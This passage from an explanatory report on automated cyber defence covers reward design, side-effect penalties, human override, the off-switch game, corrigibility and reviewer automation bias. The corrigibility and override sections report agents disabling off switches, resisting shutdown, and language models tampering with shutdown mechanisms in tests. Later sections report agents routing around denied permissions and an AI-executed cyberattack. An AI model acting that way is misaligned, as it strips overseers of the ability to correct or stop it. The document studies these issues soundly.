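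Attackers who adapt are a further difficulty. *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (2021) used the news site to compare model checking with Bayesian game theory, which treats the attacker as a player whose aims are uncertain. The two methods achieved the same utility when there was no attack, so testing them without one would not help an owner choose between them.

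Schmerl and colleagues also tested Rainbow against a small simulated attack. Without Rainbow, response times rose from about 2 seconds to over 10 and stayed there, but with it they returned to about 2 seconds under both sets of weights tested. The simulation had only one legitimate client and two malicious ones, so it can't show how many customers the defence would wrongly block on a busy site.

### Hard limits

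A hard limit forbids an action or outcome regardless of how the utility function scores it. The firm's cap of 20 suspensions therefore protects it even from unnoticed errors in the prices.

The owner has to know in advance what to forbid. Yuan and colleagues describe a check that tries each request on one copy of the news site's database and compares the result with the other copies. If a malicious request deletes the articles, the article counts no longer match, and the software reverses the change. A request that only steals data passes because it doesn't change the count. Taken literally, the check would also reverse an editor's request to add an article, a case Yuan and colleagues left out of their example.

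Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make a similar objection to general limits in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A rule against irreversible changes would stop a robot from breaking a vase, but also from breaking eggs for an omelette. The same rule would stop a security system from permanently deleting a virus.

Limits can also fail because they require action. In Yuan and colleagues' example policy, the defence slows unfamiliar attackers and blocks repeat offenders, but long-running attacks "are not tolerated under any circumstances". If the detector mistakes a mobile network's shared address for a long-running attacker, this rule requires the defence to block every customer behind it.

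### Charging for side effects

AI researchers have looked for a penalty that covers side effects nobody thought to list. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. The further the agent's actions move the world from a comparison state, called the baseline, the more the designer subtracts from its reward.

In attainable utility preservation, the penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reasoned that an action which disrupts many unrelated goals will probably also disrupt whatever the designer forgot to mention. For a state *s*, an action *a* and *n* auxiliary goals:

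penalty(*s*, *a*) = |*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still earn on the first auxiliary goal after taking action *a*. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count toward the penalty. *R* is the reward for the main task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale is the sum of the *Q* values after doing nothing, so the penalty is a proportion of what the agent could earn after doing nothing.

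Suppose the firm's auxiliary goals are paying salaries, taking orders and letting staff work from home, each worth 10 if the defence does nothing. Suspending the payroll clerk lowers the value of paying salaries to 9, so the penalty is 1/30. Cutting the outside link lowers the other two values to zero, so the penalty is 20/30. If each action earns a reward of 0.3 for probably removing an intruder, and λ is 0.67, the adjusted rewards are 0.28 for suspending the clerk and −0.15 for cutting the link. The defence therefore suspends the clerk and leaves the link alone, even though nobody specified a penalty for either action.

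Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The full version avoided all five, while an ordinary learning agent avoided two. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested the method in much larger simulated worlds, where it avoided many side effects with a single random auxiliary goal.

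The baseline needs care, because a poor choice can give a system an incentive to undo its own work. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, some agents earned a reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt so that it would break. They did so because the penalty measured differences from a world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase was broken. A defence with this baseline might remove an intruder and then let the intruder back in. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as in the formula above, removes the incentive.

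### When doing nothing is the worst choice

Penalising an action by comparing its effects with those of doing nothing works badly for security. Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files so that its owner can demand payment, is about to reach the firm's file server, and the defence has one last chance to stop it. Each of the three auxiliary goals would be worth 1 if the defence did nothing and 8 if it isolated the server. Dividing the total change of 21 by the scale of 3 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 4.7. If stopping the attack earns a reward of 1, the defence scores higher by letting the ransomware run.

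Counting only losses would remove this penalty, but it would also leave drastic responses unpenalised. Disconnecting the whole firm would leave each goal worth 2, still better than 1, so the penalty would not favour isolating one server instead. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same flaw with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

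Turner and colleagues had another reason to penalise gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can achieve more by disabling the switch than by doing nothing, and a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. In their tests, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch. This also matters for a defence, because its owner needs to be able to switch it off.

A better baseline might solve much of the problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for harm relative to a reference action that the designer can choose in advance. If the firm's reference action is to isolate the file server, that response incurs no penalty. Disconnecting everyone lowers the total from 24 to 6, so the adjusted reward for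 doing so falls to 0.5. Doing nothing now also incurs a penalty. But someone has to choose a sensible reference action for each type of emergency, and impact measures were meant to avoid that kind of list.

Another possible baseline is the performance of an agent that always delegates to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this baseline to a 2021 proposal by Kosoy. When nobody is awake to answer, delegating could be as bad as doing nothing.

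### Treating the goal as evidence

A defence can also allow for the fact that the owner's instruction may be incomplete. Suppose the payroll software's account logs in from a new server, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the account has been stolen. Leaving it open has an expected cost of $500. Suspending it has an expected cost of only $95 if it is an ordinary account, but $190,000 if the owner would lose $200,000 when salaries are late. Even if the defence assigns the second case a probability of only 1 per cent, suspension has an expected cost of about $2,000, so the defence should leave the account open or ask the owner.

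Inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this idea to reward functions. The agent considers other rewards that would also have fit the situations the designer had in mind, so it acts more carefully in new ones. Krakovna and colleagues note that the method assumes the stated reward was correct in the training environment. It would not help the firm if the owner had forgotten about lockouts from the start.

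The defence also needs the right set of candidate readings of its goal. If none of them counts late salaries as a harm, it will suspend the payroll account with complete confidence. If it considers too many readings, almost any account might be vital under one of them, and it will delay suspending an account that a thief is using.

### Owners who disagree and rules that conflict

The firm's owners may not agree on the weights. Walsh and colleagues suggested deriving utilities, where possible, from the payments and penalties in a company's existing contracts. A contract might set a price for an hour of customer downtime, but probably not for an employee's annoyance at having to log in a third time.

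Disagreement about weights doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose the security manager prefers the security weights from the ranking above and the sales director prefers the customer weights. If they average the two sets equally, Eliminate scores highest, at 0.77. It stays ahead as long as the security manager's weights count for more than about 13 per cent of the average. They therefore don't have to agree on exact numbers, and the firm can limit its questions to cases where a plausible compromise would change the response.

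Averaging rewards a manager who exaggerates. If the sales director put all the weight on annoyance, Outgun would win with an average score of 0.82 against 0.61. Asking both managers to choose between concrete outcomes, such as blocking 50 customers or spending $1,000 on extra servers, would make exaggeration harder to hide.

Rules can conflict even when everyone agrees with each of them. One rule might require the defence to suspend an account within a minute of finding that it is probably stolen, while another allows only 20 suspensions at once. If 30 accounts are probably stolen, the defence can't obey both. A model checker could search for such states in advance, and the owner could then decide which rule takes priority.

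### A rewritten goal for the firm

The firm could replace "contain any compromised account" with this:

1. *Aim.* Keep strangers out of staff accounts at the lowest expected cost. Count $10,000 for each stolen account left open and $50 for each hour an employee can't work, including time spent waiting for the help desk.
2. *Protected services.* Never suspend the accounts that run payroll, the help desk or this defence. If one looks stolen, block changes to bank details and large downloads, and call the person on duty.
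3. *Permitted actions.* For other staff accounts, demand a new login with a phone code, apply the same restrictions, or suspend the account. Do not isolate machines, cut the outside link or touch anyone else's computers without approval.
4. *Maximum.* Never have more than 20 accounts suspended at once. For further suspicious accounts, use a new login and restrictions.
5. *Expiry.* End each suspension after two hours and each restriction after 24 unless a person renews it. Reopen a suspended account only after a new login with a phone code, and restrict it for a day.
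6. *Referral.* Ask the person on duty before suspending the same account twice in a day, or when more than 20 accounts look suspicious within an hour. Until someone answers, use a new login and restrictions.
7. *Priority.* Rules 2 to 6 override rule 1. If they conflict with one another, take the mildest permitted action and refer the case.

Under this goal, suspensions can cost at most $24,000 a day (20 × 24 × $50), compared with about $200,000 for suspending everyone once. The fallback is a new login with restrictions, which still provides some protection while the system waits for an answer.

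The goal still allows several failures. Rule 4 limits only suspensions, so it doesn't cover employees who are locked out because they failed the phone-code check. If an attacker provokes 500 false alarms and one legitimate user in 20 fails the check, 25 people lose access on top of any who are suspended. If the phone-code service breaks down, everyone the defence has flagged loses access. Counting these people towards the limit would help them, but the defence would then have to admit some thieves who had failed the same check.

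Protected accounts become more attractive to thieves. An intruder in the payroll account can't change bank details, but may be able to read salaries until someone responds. The protected list may also omit a service that turns out to be vital, such as the software that opens the office doors. Even within the limits, the defence can suspend the wrong 20 people if its estimates of harm are wrong, and an attacker can use decoy accounts to use up the 20 suspensions.

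The rewritten goal also makes the firm more vulnerable to attacks that spread between machines. If ransomware reaches the file server at three in the morning, the defence can't isolate the server without approval. Letting it isolate that one server without approval would solve this, but a false alarm could then cut off everyone who needs the files.

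## When does human override work?

The firm's rewritten goal leaves the person on duty with one hard decision: whether to isolate the file server when ransomware reaches it at three in the morning. Human override is a person's power to approve, stop or reverse a response action. It helps only if the person acts in time and judges the case better than the system would, and the system carries out the decision.

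### Before, during and after an action

Requiring human approval before the system acts suits steps that nobody can undo, such as erasing an infected server whose last backup is a week old. The drawback is that the firm must wait for every action, even the correct ones.

An administrator can stop a response partway if it unfolds gradually. If a faulty defence suspends 20 accounts a minute, stopping it after ten minutes spares 1,800 of the 2,000 staff. Cutting the outside link takes effect at once, so an administrator can't stop it partway.

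Reversal works best when the harm builds up slowly. Restoring the payroll clerk's account after an hour limits the loss to about $50, but restoring the payroll software's account the day after payday is too late to pay employees on time. In October 2025, the AWS engineers stopped and reversed an automatic response by disabling the failover and putting healthy servers back into service.

### Speed and judgement

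CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute argued in a 2023 study for responding to cyberattacks at machine speed. Their main example is HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers just before the 2022 invasion. Engineers identified the program within hours, but the intruders were already inside the networks, and the program was still disabling computers at least a month later. The two institutes envisage agents that make high-stakes decisions without prior approval while people supervise, coach and audit them.

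The argument has become stronger since attackers began to use agents too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an attack that its Claude model had carried out with little human direction. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute conclude in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that defenders must now react to attacks that advance as fast as a language model produces text. But they also think that methods for controlling such agents lag well behind the agents' abilities.

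For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 staff of security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks and respond to alarms. Most wanted a person to check a language model's output before it took effect. One manager worried that a model might isolate a critical server, and a security chief asked who would be responsible for its mistakes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, finds that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

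Some interviewees disagreed. One analyst considered a late response riskier than a wrong one, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the first assessment of "impossible traveler" alerts, which the payroll clerk's two logins would set off. The interviews record opinions, so they don't show which approach is safer.

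Part of the disagreement disappears once the action is specified. Wrongly suspending an account costs the firm about $100, but wrongly isolating a server could halt its business. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an arrangement in which an AI assistant isolated individual machines automatically, while people supervised the response to critical incidents.

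### What asking a person is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine gains by letting a person overrule it. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

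Suppose the firm's defence system can either isolate a server or do nothing. Isolating the server has a 70 per cent chance of stopping an attack, worth +100, and a 30 per cent chance of only interrupting the business, worth −200. Doing nothing is worth zero.

| Choice | If isolation is right (70%) | If isolation is wrong (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | +100 | −200 | 10 |
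| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | +100 | 0 | 70 |
| Ask a judge who errs 20% of the time | +80 | −40 | 44 |

A human who judges perfectly blocks only the harmful isolations, so asking them first can't make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any beliefs the robot might hold. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, asking is strictly better than acting alone.

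For a judge who errs with probability *e*, asking is worth

70 × (1 − *e*) − 60 × *e* = 70 − 130*e*.

This falls to 10, the value of acting at once, when *e* is about 46 per cent. If the person is wrong more often than that, human override gives a worse result than acting at once.

The original game ignores the damage done while the system waits for an answer, but a real defence has to count it. With the judge who errs 20 per cent of the time, asking is better by 34 points before that damage is counted, so it stops being worthwhile when the delay does more than 34 points of damage. If an attack does 2 points of damage a minute, the person has 17 minutes to answer.

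Overconfidence also removes the defence's reason to ask the imperfect judge. If the defence believes that isolation is right with a probability of 95 per cent, its expected payoff is 85 from acting and 74 from asking. With these payoffs, it will bypass the judge whenever its confidence exceeds about 89 per cent. If the true probability is still 70 per cent, acting is worth only 10, while asking would have been worth 44.

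Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their calculations for humans who make mistakes assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

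In the game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. A network defence has many other sources, including logs it can keep reading after it acts.

### When the owner looks like an intruder

The game also assumes that the person at the switch is the owner. A self-protecting system can't rely on this, because a thief with an administrator's password would want to switch it off too.

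Suppose a faulty detector is locking out hundreds of employees at night, and an administrator logs in from home on a new laptop to order the defence to stop. Obeying would save $100,000 if the order is genuine and cost $500,000 if it comes from a thief, so the defence should obey if the probability of a thief is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. But that probability comes from the faulty detector, so the same error that is locking out employees can make the administrator's order look like an attack. If the detector reports 30 per cent, the defence refuses the order and may suspend the administrator as well.

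The firm can't solve this by telling the defence to obey every administrator account, because anyone who stole one could then switch the defence off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point: a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. CSET's requirements include both that operators can redirect or terminate a defensive agent and that the agent is secure against compromise.

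A better solution is to decide who may stop the defence without relying on its detector. The firm could require two people to confirm a shutdown with separate hardware keys, and the defence would shut down whenever both did. A thief would have to steal both keys, but the firm would have to reach two people, even in the middle of the night. To reduce that delay, it could let one person pause new suspensions for half an hour. Existing restrictions would stay in place, so a thief would gain much less from a pause than from a shutdown.

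### Willingness to be corrected

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
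4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Researchers have studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects to score 10 by continuing to work and 0 by shutting down, it gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down scores 20 instead, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. The designer could make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed by keeping the two scores equal as circumstances change.

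Soares and colleagues found two faults in this solution. The first is that an indifferent agent would not give up anything, however small, to make its new subsystems obey the shutdown command. A defence system that installs monitoring programs on 50 machines might therefore leave the command out of every program to save a second's work.

The other fault is that the adjusted score rewards an agent for arranging its own shutdown whenever things go badly. For example, an agent might score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build a device that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. When the agent is shut down, the adjustment gives it the score it would expect if the button were not pressed. With the device, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the plan at 10.

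Soares and colleagues doubted that explicit penalties for deception would help, because an agent that still benefits from deceiving people has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They also thought uncertainty about the owner's wishes would not be enough if the programmers gave the agent the wrong way to resolve it. In their example, an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The off-switch result is consistent with this objection, because it depends on the robot treating the person's decision as good evidence of what the person wants.

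A programmer can easily make a simple program stop when someone presses a button, as Soares and colleagues acknowledged. Override becomes a problem when an agent can consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Self-protection creates a simpler version of this problem even without such an agent. Security software commonly blocks attempts to switch it off, which its owners want when malware makes the attempt.

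### How reviewers fail

Even if a defence system always follows human commands, override works only when the person in charge gives good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine did not flag.

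Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured both errors among 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst sorted a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, a control group of 52 worked without them, and a third group saw only the agent's ordering of the emails. Bono, who works at Microsoft, planted one false alarm and one false all-clear among the verdicts for each queue.

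When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict cleared it too, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. When the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict flagged it too, compared with 48 per cent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts therefore seem to have become less careful mainly when the agent had cleared the email.

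Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts and needn't review the emails it clears. The first conclusion offers limited reassurance, because about half of the analysts misjudged the false alarms with or without help. Skipping review of cleared emails also removes a safeguard, since 54 per cent of the analysts who saw a false all-clear caught the mistake. Bono argues that the time saved is worth more, and found no statistically significant loss in the overall share of malicious emails caught.

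The analysts who saw the verdicts agreed with 88 per cent of the correct alarms and 54 per cent of the false ones. Judging an email is a different task from approving an isolation, but if the reviewer in the server example had the same rates, asking would be worth about 29, compared with 70 for a perfect reviewer and 10 for acting at once. Asking would still be better than acting at once, provided the delay reduced its value by less than 19.

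*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study, gives a more encouraging picture of human restraint. Six experienced analysts at one security operations centre used an AI assistant on 108 tickets, or reported incidents. The assistant could read data but not change anything, and it drafted a report that ended with a recommendation. The analysts often kept the draft almost word for word, but on 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action and recommended no action instead. They never added or strengthened an action. Nobody independently checked whether they were right. The analysts also chose which tickets to bring to the assistant, so the results may not apply to a tired beginner who has to review everything.

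Participants showed less restraint in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the group that relied on human approval, they allowed 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts (96 of 238). Among the first 94 participants, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower with permission rules written in advance than with human approval. An owner therefore can't assume that rules written beforehand will be stricter than decisions made at the time.

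A prompt may also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. "Suspend account SVC-0417?" looks routine to someone who doesn't know that the account is used to pay salaries. Similarly, the people who approved patches in November 2026 may not have known which systems depended on the patched software.

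Too many prompts can end the review. At five minutes each, the firm's 22 flagged accounts take one person just under two hours a day. If an attacker provokes 500 more alarms, the day's review takes about 43 hours, and the reviewer can then fall behind or stop reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little; some reports involved both. Since all the reports are of trouble, we can't tell from them how often approval works.

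Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated overreliance on the model the highest risk of the five they assessed. One manager said that because the tool works well, people skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. Most interviewees still wanted models to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to people. That would add to the alarms that wear reviewers out, and it would cause more lockouts if the model can also act on its own alarms.

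Better prompts may help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, although this takes more of their time. In the field study, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks, but adopted it after it began attaching screenshots of its sources, which they could check at a glance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in the prompt whether the user can undo the action. It also notes that agents tend to look for another route when someone denies a request. If the person on duty refuses to let the defence isolate the file server, it could produce nearly the same result by suspending the accounts of everyone who uses the server, so a refusal has to rule out the effect as well as the command.

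### Facebook's outage of October 2021

A well-informed person with full authority can still fail if the controls depend on the system that has broken. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and the company's other services were down for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week*. Facebook (2021) explained the causes the next day.

During routine maintenance, staff ran a command to assess the capacity of the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

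An automatic protection then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it is programmed to treat its own connection as faulty and withdraw the BGP route that leads to it. This makes sense when one site fails, because users can go to another. On 4 October every site lost contact at once and withdrew its routes, so the rest of the internet couldn't find the DNS servers, even though they were still working. The rule didn't take into account how many other servers were withdrawing their routes.

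Engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or through the separate one meant for emergencies, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their internal tools. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but they were slowed down by strict physical security and by routers designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. After restoring the network, they brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and power use could have caused new crashes. They had practised this in drills, but never for the loss of the whole network.

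Facebook considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a reasonable defence of the locked doors and hardened routers, which keep intruders out, but a weaker one of repair tools that stop working when DNS does, because that dependence doesn't obviously protect anything.

### Keeping a way back in

Many organisations keep an emergency account that can restore the others. It has to be exempt from automatic suspension, or a mass lockout would disable it too. Attackers will target it, as they will the organisation's other protected accounts, so the organisation should store the password and hardware key offline, use the account only in emergencies, and alert several people whenever someone logs in. It should also test the account regularly, since a forgotten expiry date could make it useless when it is needed.

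People must also be able to reach the emergency key without relying on the broken system. The day after Facebook's outage, network operator Jeff Shultz recommended physical keys for controlled rooms. He added that the keys must not be locked behind the access system they are meant to bypass (quoted in Kumari, 2021, *Disaster Recovery Process*).

A separate control network lets engineers reach machines when the main network fails, but it also needs maintenance. *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, a practitioner's article, points out that most network devices have only one port for such a connection, so a single fault or maintenance work can cut it. With many devices, some of these links will always be down. A separate network is therefore more useful as a backup than as the usual way in, provided someone checks that it doesn't share a power supply, login service or DNS with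 the main network.

If a system's action expires unless a person renews it, nobody needs access to the system to undo it. Some routers handle configuration changes this way, restoring the old settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. An engineer who has accidentally cut off their own access can't confirm, so the router undoes the mistake. But expiry reverses only the system's own action. If Facebook's servers had automatically restored their routes, computers elsewhere on the internet could have reached them again, but the data centres would still have been disconnected.

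For the file server, a time limit is a compromise between waiting for approval and letting the defence act indefinitely. The defence could isolate the server for 30 minutes while it calls the person on duty. A false alarm would cost up to $50,000 in the middle of the working day, if all 2,000 employees needed the files, but very little at three in the morning, so the firm could permit this only at night. If nobody answers and the ransomware is still active after 30 minutes, reconnecting the server would be disastrous, so the isolation should continue as long as there are fresh signs of an attack. However, an attacker could forge those signs to keep the server offline, and the firm would still need a second person to call.

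Another approach is to call people only for cases that the system hasn't learned to handle. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor to detect such cases for an agent in the CAGE 2 gym. During training, the monitor records how often each action in a given situation leads to each new situation. When the agent is running, the monitor uses that record to check how probable the latest event was. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, it treats the case as unfamiliar so that experts can take over.

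Like any anomaly detector, the monitor will send people some harmless cases just because they are unfamiliar, and an attacker could add more by doing odd but harmless things. The monitor can also miss harmful actions that look familiar. For example, suspending the payroll software's account may look like every other suspension in the training data, so the monitor would let it pass. Samaddar and colleagues' method can detect when the agent faces a situation unlike its training data, but the owner still has to list the accounts that are too important to lose.
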